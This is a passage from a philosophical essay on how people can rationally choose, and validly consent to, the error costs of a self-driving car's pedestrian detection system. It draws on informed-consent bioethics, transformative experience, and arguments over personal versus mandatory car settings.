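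The decision can then depend almost entirely on two numbers that nobody knows. Say that a new setting for the car is 10 points better than the old one across all the outcomes that a passenger can name, and that she would expect it to be 300 points worse if something else happened. With a 5% probability of something else, the new setting comes out at

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 300 = -5.5,$$

and she should keep the old one. With a probability of 3%, it comes out at +0.7 and she should switch. It is hard to imagine what evidence would favour 5% over 3%.

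Statisticians have worked on the probability, because biologists want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. Schipper shows how to read one family of their formulas as the beliefs of a person who expects surprises. After $T$ observations of $k$ different kinds, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}.$$

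$\theta$ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the outset, and $\alpha$ how much each past surprise adds to her expectation of more. Suppose that test drivers have recorded 100 failures of 20 kinds. If $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 1/101, or about 1%. This rule goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. If $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the same records give a chance of 11/101, or about 11%. The approach also assumes that the same process keeps producing the failures, so a software update or a move to another city could make the record misleading.

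The value of "something else" is even harder to determine. In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø interpret it as how much a person generally likes being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson think she can do better by consulting experience. For instance, the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been harmful, which would be a reason to give the catch-all a negative value. That seems right, since someone who hopes to discover a new genre at a film festival may not want surprises from her car. But while she can judge from past experience whether the value is positive or negative, she can hardly judge how large it is, and the calculation above depended on its size. Getting the size right matters less if the chooser can change the setting later.

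### Not knowing what an outcome will be worth

The remaining gap would exist even if someone had listed every outcome and measured its probability. It is central to the philosopher L. A. Paul's widely discussed argument about choices such as whether to become a parent. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To choose rationally, in the sense of standard decision theory, a person has to give a value to each possible outcome of her options.
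2. In some choices, an outcome's value depends on what it would be like for her to live through it.
3. Some experiences are so new to her that she can learn what they are like only by having them. Other people's reports aren't enough.
4. So she cannot give the outcome a value before she chooses.
5. So she cannot make the choice rationally in that sense.

The third step builds on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can read everything written about colour and still not know what it is like to see red. Paul sees a further difficulty when an experience also changes what a person cares about, since whether it was worth having may depend on whether she judges it by her old values or her new ones. Villiger (2024) sums up what this means for the would-be parent by saying that rational decision-making has reached "a dead end".

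Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, grant that for some people what parenthood feels like matters to the choice, that only parents have access to important parts of that feeling, and that the ignorance involved is unusual. Decision theory was made for the ordinary case, in which someone doesn't know which of several familiar experiences she will have, but a future parent can't list the possible experiences. She may not know, for example, that there is a kind of tiredness in which one still functions reasonably well. Steele and Stefánsson therefore classify her situation as one in which she expects her awareness to grow.

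They part with Paul over whether she can still put a value on the outcome. They suggest that she ask how someone with her present preferences and beliefs, who differed from her only in being more aware, would judge it. She usually won't be sure of the answer, but she can give probabilities to several answers and take the average. If $v_i^+$ are the valuations that she thinks she may come to have, the present value of an outcome $o$ is

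$$v(o) = \sum_i P(v_i^+)\, v_i^+(o).$$

A commuter who thinks it 70% likely that she will come to rate the needless braking at −2, and 30% likely that she will rate it at −10, should rate it at −4.4 today. The formula holds only if she expects her awareness to grow and nothing else about her to change, expects the probabilities of the outcomes themselves to stay the same, and does not care which valuation she ends up with.

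The reply convincingly rebuts the inference that people can't assign a value to an experience if they don't know what it is like. They can learn how much others came to like or hate it without learning how it feels, and they need only those likes and dislikes to calculate the average. The reply also doesn't depend on the future parent being unaware of anything, since the same calculation works if she is merely unsure how she will react. It is weaker where the experience changes a person's preferences, because the imagined adviser is supposed to share her present ones. Steele and Stefánsson concede that their principle may rarely apply.

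Paul's argument applies to only part of the choice of error costs, because it concerns outcomes whose value depends on what they are like for the chooser. The main reason not to run over a pedestrian has nothing to do with how it would feel to the person who set the costs, and a participant can know it would be terrible without having been through it. The argument has more force for life inside the car. The commuter would learn more from a month of driving than from any description of the braking, though other owners' reports would give her at least the probabilities for her average. The argument has most force for a person who sets the costs herself and later learns that the car has killed someone it would have detected under another setting. Few people could say in advance what living with that would be like, or whether they would still stand by the number they chose.

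## What informed consent requires

Doctors and lawyers have spent decades on a similar problem, which is deciding when a patient's agreement to an operation or drug trial counts, even though the patient doesn't know everything that will follow. The standard they developed is informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, its most important role in medicine is to make legitimate an intervention that would otherwise be impermissible. For example, cutting a patient open is an assault unless she has agreed to it.

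### The elements and their origin

Bioethicists usually name five elements of informed consent. The person has to be competent (able to understand the matter and decide about it). Whoever asks for her consent has to disclose the relevant information, and she has to understand it. She has to decide voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation, and she has to authorise the intervention, for instance with a signature. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), reports a common view that these conditions are each necessary and together sufficient. A longer list in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* adds a recommendation from the professional.

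The term "informed consent" comes from a 1957 California court case, *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees*. Martin Salgo suffered from cramps in his legs, and doctors injected a contrast agent into his aorta to find the blockage on an X-ray. He woke up the next day with his legs paralysed. The doctors admitted that they hadn't fully explained the dangers. The court held that a physician violates his duty if he withholds facts that a patient needs for an "intelligent consent". It also accepted that full disclosure could sometimes harm a patient, and left open how much a doctor has to disclose.

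American courts at first went by what doctors customarily told their patients. In 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this professional standard in *Canterbury v. Spence*. Jerry Canterbury, a clerk at the FBI, was partly paralysed after back surgery and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon had warned only of possible "weakness", and later said that he had avoided a plainer warning so as not to put the patient off. The court decided that a doctor has to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know in making the decision. (Canterbury still lost before the jury.)

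This reasonable-patient standard requires disclosing the facts that matter to the choice. A patient needs to hear about a serious risk even if surgeons seldom mention it, but she doesn't need the history of her disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes an individual standard, which covers whatever this particular patient would find relevant given her own, perhaps unusual, values. The two standards can also differ for a car. Any reasonable buyer would want to know how many people a setting overlooks, but a buyer whose daughter uses a wheelchair would also want a separate figure for wheelchair users. The German survey could not have supplied that figure because it put all people in a single category.

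In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treated consent as an autonomous authorisation, which moved the emphasis from what the doctor says to what the patient does. Dougherty explains that such an account requires understanding but not disclosure, because the understanding can come from any source. For example, a heart surgeon who needs a heart operation may already know the risks.

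### An argument that nobody can consent to a configuration

If consent depends on understanding, the German survey seems to lead straight to a sceptical conclusion:

1. Valid consent requires a person to understand the consequences that matter to her choice.
2. People who set error costs cannot understand those consequences.
3. So they cannot validly consent to a configuration.

In Dougherty's terms, consent is valid if it releases someone from a duty. The conclusion therefore means that a manufacturer couldn't defend what the car does to a person by pointing out that she had agreed to it. Her choice about how to weigh the car's possible errors could still have value.

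The premise about understanding has strong support in the Nuremberg Code, a response to the Nazi doctors' experiments, which requires that a research subject know and understand enough to make an "enlightened decision". The survey's reversal supports the premise about the consequences of errors.

### How much a person has to understand

Gutmann Koch (2024) proposes that the law put less weight on technical disclosure and require physicians to ensure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment.

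Many people who take part in medical research don't fully understand its risks and purpose. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021) cites a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Of these patients, 29% wrongly believed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. When asked whether a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment, 64% didn't answer correctly. If valid consent requires full understanding, many of these patients didn't validly consent, and the trials wronged them.

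A demanding standard of consent could condemn common practice and still be right, because common practice may be bad. But Millum and Bromwich have a better argument against such a standard, which uses two imaginary trials of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first trial, the researcher knows only about A and B, and nobody knows about C or D. She tells a volunteer about A and B, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees. In the second, the researcher also knows about C but hides it, and otherwise says the same things. The volunteer's consent seems valid in the first trial and invalid in the second. Yet he understands the same things in both, so his limited understanding can't be what makes his consent invalid.

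Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure and understanding have separate purposes. Disclosure prevents the person asking for consent from controlling the answer by controlling the facts. She therefore has to reveal what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant to the decision and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The other person needs to understand only enough to really be consenting, and to this act rather than another. He has to know that he is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting, but he doesn't have to understand the risks.

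Dougherty agrees that consent can be valid even when some dangers haven't been discovered. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 and disclosed every risk then known didn't invalidate the patient's consent by failing to mention radioactivity, whereas a researcher who failed to mention it in 2000 would have.

Dougherty uses another imaginary case to argue that a person does have to understand the risks. A refugee lies trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the building with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic uses gestures, which convey only that moving the refugee is possible, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

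The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee knows what being moved is, so the consent would apparently be valid on Millum and Bromwich's account. But the medic can't tell from the thumbs-up whether the refugee would rather run a 50% risk of paralysis or a 10% risk of death. Dougherty argues that the medic therefore can't rely on the thumbs-up and has to act in the refugee's best interests instead. On this view, people must understand the major risks and benefits and the alternatives for their consent to be valid, even when nobody is to blame if they don't. They don't need to understand minor side effects.

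Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's view of consent has been described in two ways. O'Neill had argued in 2003 that bioethicists use "autonomy" in too many senses for it to support the whole practice of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, her book with Manson, *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), defended consent as a protection against deceit, coercion and other abuse. For that purpose, a patient doesn't have to hear about or understand every risk, as long as she can readily get the information if she suspects abuse. Dougherty, however, counts Manson and O'Neill among those with demanding views, because they think consent requires successful communication, in which the patient understands what the doctor has a duty to disclose. Both descriptions can be right if that duty covers only a few matters. A car maker could then do more for its customers by publishing test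 results for each setting, where journalists and engineers can check them, than by making every buyer scroll through them.

Dougherty's position seems the most convincing because it explains both the radium and the refugee cases. Under it, the sceptic can claim only that a person who sets error costs has to understand the major risks of a setting and the alternatives to it, which is weaker than the original premise.

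### Whether a warning about the unknown is enough

The volunteer in Millum and Bromwich's example learned that there might be unknown risks, but a car buyer may need to know more than that. Dougherty discusses the objection that a novice diver who has never heard of water pressure can't accept its risks, because she has no idea what she is accepting. The reply is that people can know roughly how likely and how bad the possible outcomes are without understanding what they consist of. A patient can accept "a large chance of minor side effects" even if she can't follow an explanation of the effects.

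So the warning has to indicate, at least roughly, how serious the unforeseen effects might be. "Changing this setting may have unforeseen effects" is true of every setting, so it doesn't help the buyer judge the risk. "Our test fleet has driven ten million kilometres with this setting, and the surprises so far were all minor" would be much more useful, if true.

A warning also has little effect on someone who thinks she already knows what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one reply, that poor comprehension doesn't invalidate consent if the patient is aware of it and withholds judgement. She can then take her ignorance into account, for example by asking for more time. The survey's participants probably lacked this awareness, since few of them can have suspected that their answers might backfire. Someone who wrongly believes that higher costs mean fewer missed pedestrians needs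 to be told that this belief is false, because a general reminder that the future is uncertain won't correct it.

The warning also can't cover what the maker could easily have found out. Suppose a company lets buyers set how heavily each kind of error counts but never runs the resulting settings on test images. Millum and Bromwich would fault the company but wouldn't say it illegitimately controlled the buyer's decision, because it knows no more than she does. Dougherty extends the duty to disclose to facts the company could reasonably be expected to know, so the buyer's consent is invalid if she gave it because she wasn't told them. Dougherty's version suits AI systems better, because without it a company could keep its customers' consent valid by deliberately not testing anything.

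### Which gaps disclosure can close

Whether people can understand the consequences of error costs depends on which of the four gaps in their knowledge stands in the way.

The most familiar gap in medicine is ordinary uncertainty. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a headache from it, and a doctor can tell patients this. A car maker could likewise tell buyers how often each setting makes the car brake when nobody is there, per thousand kilometres of city driving. Many patients misjudge statistical information even when it is in plain language, so giving buyers a figure doesn't guarantee that they will understand it. Still, the remedy is better communication, which is possible in both cases.

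An uncomputed consequence is even easier to disclose, because a computer can produce it on demand. Next to each setting, a screen could show how many people the system overlooked in a set of test photographs, as Chan and colleagues counted after their survey. These counts cover a major risk and the alternatives, the kind of information Dougherty thinks a person must have. They leave out a lot, such as the tendency to label some doubtful shapes as traffic signs, but leaving things out is sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that consent forms listing all the very serious risks can become so long that people understand less, and a complete account of 30 error costs would surely have the same effect.

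When a buyer is unaware of a danger, it matters whether anyone else is aware of it. If she has never considered that the car might swerve to avoid a pedestrian who isn't there, but the engineers have, they can tell her in one sentence. If nobody has thought of it, she resembles the patient of 1900. Nobody can warn her about the danger, so nobody has wronged her by not doing so.

Disclosure can't teach a person in advance what a transformative experience will be worth to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes such experiences among the cases in which comprehension stays poor despite every effort. It also reports a reply by Villiger and others that consent remains valid if the patient knows about this limit and prefers the treatment anyway. That seems right for a commuter who can't tell how much the needless braking will annoy her, because she knows that she is taking a chance and roughly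 what it involves.

The sceptical argument therefore fails, because its premises are true of different consequences. Valid consent doesn't require people to understand most of the effects that they can't learn about beforehand. Somebody can calculate and show them the effects they do need to understand, such as how many people a setting overlooks compared with its alternatives. The survey's participants hadn't seen any such comparison, so the sceptic would have been right about them if anyone had treated their answers as consent.

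But an effect can be both unforeseeable and enormous. In that case no one can estimate even its rough size, and Dougherty's reply about the diver no longer helps. Medicine has the same problem and has dealt with it largely by adding other protections alongside consent.

### Two medical cases and a slider

Volunteers in a first-in-human drug trial take a substance that researchers have tested only in the laboratory and on animals. The purpose of the trial is to find out what it does to people, so neither the researchers nor the volunteers can know its effects in advance. But the volunteers can know which drug they will take, what the animal tests showed, and that something unexpected may happen.

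Volunteers don't have to rely on this knowledge alone. Before the trial starts, an independent review board judges whether the risks are acceptable, and its members can assess the animal data far better than most volunteers can. A volunteer can also leave the trial at any time. She can't undo a dose she has already taken, but she can decide whether to accept each further dose in light of the earlier ones. If the sponsor pays for injuries, an unexpected injury is also less bad for her, so she can reasonably accept the risk with less understanding of it, even though the compensation doesn't make her better informed.

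A person who gives broad consent donates blood or tissue for unspecified future research, and knows even less about what will happen because the studies don't exist yet. Since 2018, American federal regulations have allowed donors to authorise later uses without a new consent for each one. Its defenders usually argue that the physical intervention is over once the sample is stored, and that review boards or similar committees can examine later studies as they come up. Donors can generally withdraw what is left of the sample, but not the results of finished studies.

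Experts are uncertain how much a donor has to understand. Millum and Bromwich describe a study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who asked a panel of specialists which facts about a biobank, a store of donated biological samples, people must understand to give valid consent. The panel agreed on a list. The researchers then showed the panel that a third of potential donors didn't understand everything on the list, even after reviewing the material and retaking the test. For several items, more than 30% of the panel was now unwilling to exclude donors who didn't understand them. Some panel members may have lowered their standard for convenience. Others speculated that they had confused what a donor should be told with what she has to understand, the distinction that Millum and Bromwich defend.

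Broad consent still needs a boundary. Dougherty imagines someone who agrees to an unspecified surprise and then gets a punch. That person can fairly complain that she didn't agree to this, because she had a certain class of surprises in mind. Similarly, a donor to "medical research" has a class of uses in mind, which probably excludes selling her genetic profile to an insurer. Rooney and Foley (2018), in *An Online Consent Maturity Model*, explain why such boundaries are hard to maintain for data. Companies can link records in ways nobody foresaw when collecting them, and then infer, for example, who is vulnerable to an illness and should pay more for insurance. Broad consent is therefore easier to defend for tissue that stays under a committee's supervision than for data that anyone can copy.

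Suppose a car's settings menu has a slider labeled "How bad is it to overlook a person?" that runs from 1 to 1,000,000. The maker has fixed the cost of a false alarm at 1, and the system has only two labels, person and road. At the lowest setting, the car follows the equal-cost rule. At the highest, it reports a person whenever the estimated probability of one is above about one in a million. A buyer who pushes the slider to the top to be careful will probably get a car that detects people everywhere and hardly moves.

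She is competent, and nobody has forced her. It is less clear that she meets even Millum and Bromwich's modest requirement of knowing what she is permitting. She knows she is moving a slider, but she may think she is telling the company how much she values human life. The company would take her answer as permission to run the car with a threshold of one in a million. Dougherty's example of a stomach examination suggests how a buyer could meet the requirement. A nurse announces a biopsy, and the patient wrongly insists that the doctor is only going to take photographs, but says he agrees to either. His consent to the biopsy is valid despite his false belief, because he has both procedures in mind and permits both. A buyer could similarly agree to whatever threshold follows from her number, as long as she realised that the number sets a threshold and knew roughly which thresholds were possible.

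The buyer has few of the protections that make the medical cases defensible. A regulator may have approved the car, but no review board checks her setting unless the approval covers the slider's whole range. She can move the slider back, whereas a trial volunteer can't undo a dose she has swallowed. But doctors watch the volunteer for side effects, while the buyer usually won't notice that her car has overlooked a pedestrian until it nearly hits one. Where motor insurance is compulsory, money is available for the injured, but most of it goes to people outside the car, who never agreed to the setting.

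Refusing is also harder for the buyer than for a patient. A patient who declines an operation keeps her body as it was, but if the buyer leaves the slider alone, the car still weighs errors according to the default setting. The maker could help the buyer considerably by limiting the slider to a range that independent engineers have tested, showing the results for each position, and recommending one.

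A slider may even create an impression of consent by giving people so much control. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes meaningful participation in AI as a ladder with three rungs. People first have to be informed, then they can consent, and only then can they have agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. The slider offers buyers agency without first informing them. The ladder is a moral proposal rather than a finding, and the paper's 12 interviews were with researchers, developers, activists and data workers, not with people configuring machines. But the order of the rungs is plausible, because someone who moves a control without knowing what it does affects the outcome but hardly shapes it.

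### Preference, accepted terms and delegation

Much of what people call consent to an AI system is something else, and the difference affects how much they have to know.

A preference is a state of mind, and reporting one doesn't by itself give anyone permission, as consent does. If a man tells a friend that he would enjoy a kiss from a colleague, the colleague still has to ask before kissing him. The participants in the German survey reported preferences about a car that nobody was going to drive. They authorised no one to do anything, so they gave no consent that could be invalid. Consent would become an issue only if a company installed the resulting cost matrix and cited the survey as its permission.

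Accepting terms is a public act, so it looks more like consent, but people often don't know what the terms say. Dougherty holds that people who tick the box without reading terms of reasonable length have chosen their ignorance and are responsible for it. But according to Rooney and Foley, many online agreements are so long and legalistic that clicking "I Agree" protects the company from legal sanction without informing the customer. Ajmani and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that broad terms of service can't feasibly create real consent. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Dougherty allows chosen ignorance only about some facts and only after proper disclosure. Ticking a box under two pages of clear text might settle who is responsible for a minor side effect, but accepting terms with a clause on page 40 about how often the car overlooks children would not settle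 who is responsible for that risk.

Delegation is the most promising of the three for people who don't want to think about thresholds. Some patients would rather ask their doctor to decide for them. Bioethicists usually dislike waivers that let the doctor do whatever he or she considers appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, waivers that the patient can take back at any time are easier to accept, because informed consent is her right and not her duty. A car buyer could delegate in the same way by accepting the engineers' setting unless she later asks for control.

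She would then need to understand the agent instead of the cost matrix. She would need to know who decides, what they are competent to judge, what they gain from each setting, and how she can take the decision back. Ordinary people routinely find out these things about doctors, lawyers and garages. The answers may not favour the car's manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in smooth rides and few needless stops. A consumer association or a road-safety institute might deserve more trust.

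The agent could even be a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia, in an entry revised in 2025, discusses algorithms and large language models that may one day reliably predict which treatments a patient will be glad to have had, including some she now refuses. A similar program might predict which setting a driver will approve of after a year on the road. If a company imposed that setting, even an accurate prediction of her approval would not amount to her consent. But if she asked the program to choose for her, knew who had built it and could overrule it, she would have delegated the decision.

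## Choosing for people who have not agreed

A buyer who understands her car's error settings and knowingly picks one has given informed consent. But a pedestrian crossing in front of the car bears most of the risk of a missed detection, and nobody has asked for his consent. The buyer's consent releases others only from duties they owe her. She can therefore accept the jolts of needless braking, but she can't release the manufacturer from its duty to take care that the car doesn't run over someone else.

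### What an owner can agree to

The philosopher Jason Millar has nevertheless argued that owners should decide. Chan and colleagues introduce his argument with the tunnel problem, in which a self-driving car with one passenger is approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Millar compares this choice to end-of-life care, where doctors have to seek the patient's informed consent rather than decide for her. He argues that engineers and manufacturers should likewise leave such a personal choice to the people involved.

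The analogy with medical consent holds for an owner who would rather hit the wall, because she gives up her own life, much like a patient who refuses a ventilator. It fails for an owner who would rather hit the child, because she is deciding about someone else's life, and no hospital gives a patient that power. Even the wall isn't hers alone to choose if her sister is in the passenger seat. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves, so the analogy fails for the answer most of them gave.

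Going outside isn't much of an agreement to the risks of traffic, though the owner might claim it is, because many pedestrians have no other way to get to work and can't see which setting an approaching car has. Bracanović argues that a customer can reasonably presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring her a pizza, since he earns his wages that way, but not that he would agree to her car running him over so that it doesn't crash into a truck.

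An owner who chooses how her car should err is mostly trading needless stops against missed pedestrians, and is seldom deciding whether to sacrifice herself. Needless stops annoy her and endanger the driver behind. Her consent covers only what those stops do to her, not the risks to the other driver or to pedestrians.

### Personal and mandatory settings

Some legal scholars would still let passengers choose. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that lets passengers set the moral approach their car will take in an unavoidable accident. The manufacturer would only have to provide the knob and make sure it works. The knob would at least show who made the decision. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ask whether a buyer who knowingly chose one version of a car's moral algorithm is to blame for the harm that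 follows. If so, an injured pedestrian could sue the buyer, but would still have had no say in the setting.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for a single mandatory setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. They think drivers themselves would be worse off if they could choose their own settings. In one of their examples, which Pan (2022) summarises in *Autonomous cars*, one car carries two people, another carries one, and an accident will kill everyone in one of the cars. If both cars have to minimise deaths, one person dies. If each car protects its own occupants, either car is equally likely to be the one whose occupants die, so the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, so everyone's risk of dying in such an accident is one in three under the mandatory setting and one in two under selfish settings.

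A problem arises when one of them, Johanna, can choose for herself. Suppose chance decides which of the two cars can swerve, and Johanna's setting applies to whichever car she is in. Her risk of death is then as follows.

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

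If only Johanna chooses the selfish setting, for example, she dies only when she is alone in her car (a chance of one in three) and the other car is the one that can swerve (one in two). Her risk is then one in six, compared with one in three if everyone chooses the moral setting. The selfish setting lowers her risk by the same amount whatever the others choose. The others have the same incentive, but if everyone chooses the selfish setting, everyone's risk rises to one in two. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. According to Gogoll and Müller, even people who started with the moral setting would switch once they noticed others taking advantage of them, and only the state can prevent this.

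Owners face a similar temptation when they choose how their cars should err. An owner benefits if her car makes few needless stops, but her safety on foot depends on other people's cars. If all owners choose the smoother ride, they are all less safe when walking. Gogoll and Müller defend a mandatory setting by appealing to mutual advantage, but a child, or an adult who can't afford a car, gets no smooth ride in return for the added risk. For these people, the case for a mandatory setting has to rest on what drivers owe them.

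Bonnefon and colleagues found signs of the same temptation in six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In the first, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of the sacrifice if it would save one pedestrian. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in a car, in some cases with a relative, and rated how likely they would be to buy it on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths.

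In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that kills its own passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car the respondents would buy.

The remaining two surveys were about regulation, which is Gogoll and Müller's remedy. In one, 376 people rated whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, and the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the car would save ten lives. In the other, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a car, and the median was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a mandatory setting might cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the adoption of a safer technology.

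The surveys may exaggerate this danger, because nobody could buy such a car in 2015 and in each scenario it was certain who would die. Krügel ran a representative survey in Germany about manoeuvres that shift risks between road users in ordinary traffic, and found participants willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of others. Choosing how an AI system should err also shifts risks rather than selecting victims, so this survey is probably the better guide, although its participants didn't actually have to take on any risk.

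Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings for cars. He argues that by mandating a setting, the state would treat some people merely as means to save others. People could also become afraid if they knew this, as they would if hospitals were allowed to kill one healthy patient and give his organs to five dying ones. He wants cars to have no rule for choosing one human life over another.

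A camera system can follow this advice only partly. It can put all people in one category, as the German survey did, so that no setting ranks one person above another. But it still needs a rule for how bad missing a person is compared with raising a false alarm.

A mandatory minimum seems the best answer. Regulators could set how reliably every car must detect people at a given distance, and let owners choose among settings that meet the requirement. Owners then couldn't reduce other people's safety below that minimum for their own benefit. The range above the minimum should probably be narrow, since a car that brakes for shadows also endangers the driver behind it.

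### Consent outside the clinic

If an owner can't consent for pedestrians, a company could try asking the pedestrians themselves, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that informed consent is the wrong model for such decisions.

1. Consent has to come from particular people, but nobody can identify precisely whom an engineering project will affect.
2. Everyone who is asked to consent can refuse, and a project can't realistically give a veto to everyone it affects.
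3. Consent is an answer to a finished proposal, while people affected by a public decision should also take part in developing the alternatives. (Hansson considers this the most important point.)
4. So informed consent is unsuitable for a company's dealings with groups, though it may suit its dealings with individual customers and employees.

How hard it is to identify everyone affected depends on the project. A company that wants to run delivery robots inside one warehouse can list everyone who works there, but a car manufacturer would have to list everyone who might walk near a road, including tourists and people not yet born.

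The veto is a greater obstacle. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one patient can overrule many expert physicians. Her refusal mainly affects her own body, but a refusal by one resident would decide for a whole town. In a town of 10,000 people, each with a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a setting, the chance that all of them agree is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

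or about 1 in 22,000. Nor would a veto protect everyone. If it kept out a car that is safer than human drivers, the people whom human drivers went on to hit would bear the cost, and they wouldn't have agreed to that either.

Jukka Varelius replied to the veto objection in 2009. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that consent with a veto can have some uses even in collective decisions. That is plausible for a small group facing an unusual risk, such as a dozen households on a street where a company wants to test prototypes, but such consent doesn't help with cars on public roads.

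*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) gives some support to Hansson's view that people need to take part in developing alternatives. Most patients accept the purpose of medicine, so they can concentrate on whether a treatment's risks are worth taking, but people often dispute what a technology is for. Opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts, for example, objected that the masts served only luxury, since the older network was good enough for messages. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to medicine, covering the choices made before development, and that it should give the individual less decisive authority.

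A defender of consent could reply that people can help shape a proposal instead of only accepting a finished one. Participants in the German survey, for example, supplied the numbers for the matrix. But the researchers had already chosen the six categories, the scale and the photographs, and nobody could propose a lower speed limit instead of a more sensitive camera. Participation therefore comes in degrees, but most of Hansson's objection still stands. He is right that consent can't be the standard for pedestrians, and some other kind of authority has to replace it.

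### Majorities and regulators

An individual who consents gives up a claim of her own. A majority decision binds even the people who voted against it, but it needs a fair procedure in which the affected people can vote. A regulator or other accountable body decides for people who may never have voted on the matter. Its authority comes from a legal mandate and from courts or a parliament that can correct it.

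Accountable bodies already authorise risks in road traffic. No city asks each pedestrian to consent to a speed limit of 50 km/h instead of 30, although the higher limit puts pedestrians at greater risk. The authorities owe them reasons for the limit, a way to challenge it and compensation if a driver injures them. Pedestrians can reasonably expect the same for the weight a self-driving car is set to give each kind of error.

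A majority's approval doesn't settle whether a decision is right. Bracanović compares mandatory settings with capital punishment and euthanasia, where a referendum can produce a law without resolving the ethical question. Chan and colleagues add that a car that simply followed the majority's intuitions could systematically discriminate against vulnerable minorities.

The Moral Machine experiment shows that a survey's size alone doesn't justify acting on its results. It collected more than 40 million answers about self-driving cars from over two million people. Some questions asked them to choose between the lives of athletes and of overweight people. Critics replied that even building this distinction into a car could violate basic human rights. If they are right, no number of answers could authorise doing so.

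The participants in Chan and colleagues' survey were volunteers who represented nobody, so the survey was not even a vote. Its results are best used as advice to a regulator, who could also consult a citizens' panel and would remain responsible for the decision.

### How combining answers changes the setting

Even a regulator who wants to follow the public's answers has to combine hundreds of them into one cost matrix. Suppose two participants both assign a cost of 100 to a false alarm, but one assigns a cost of 100 to overlooking a person and the other assigns 1,000,000. A system based only on the first participant's answers would report a person when the probability that one is present is above 50%, while a system based only on the second's would do so above 0.01%.

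Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents, which are the positions of the sliders. For costs of 100 ($10^2$) and 1,000,000 ($10^6$), the average exponent is 4, which gives a cost of $10^4$, or 10,000. Averaging the costs themselves gives 500,050. One could also average the two thresholds and calculate the cost that their average implies.

| What is averaged | Combined cost of a miss | Threshold for reporting a person |
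|---|---|---|
| Slider positions | 10,000 | 1% |
| Costs | 500,050 | 0.02% |
| Thresholds | 300 | 25% |

Each row uses the same two answers, but the resulting cars would behave very differently. Averaging the costs gives a setting close to the second participant's, while averaging the thresholds favours the first. Averaging the slider positions assumes that the step from 1 to 10 matters as much as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000, even though the result looks like a compromise.

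The method of combining answers also determines how much one person can change the result by exaggerating. If 99 people answer 100 and one answers 1,000,000, the average answer is 10,099, about a hundred times what everyone else answered. Averaging the slider positions instead gives an answer of about 110, and the median is 100. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that groups could distort a survey on purpose, and their method makes this harder. The median ignores the exaggerated answer, but it would also ignore a sincere minority with good reason to give a high answer, such as blind pedestrians.

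Whoever combines the answers must also choose how to weight them. In the German survey, people in the passenger's position gave 2,744 answers and people outside the car gave 2,301. If every answer counts equally, passengers have 54% of the influence on the combined matrix. The two perspectives could instead get equal weight, or pedestrians could get more because they are more likely to die in a collision.

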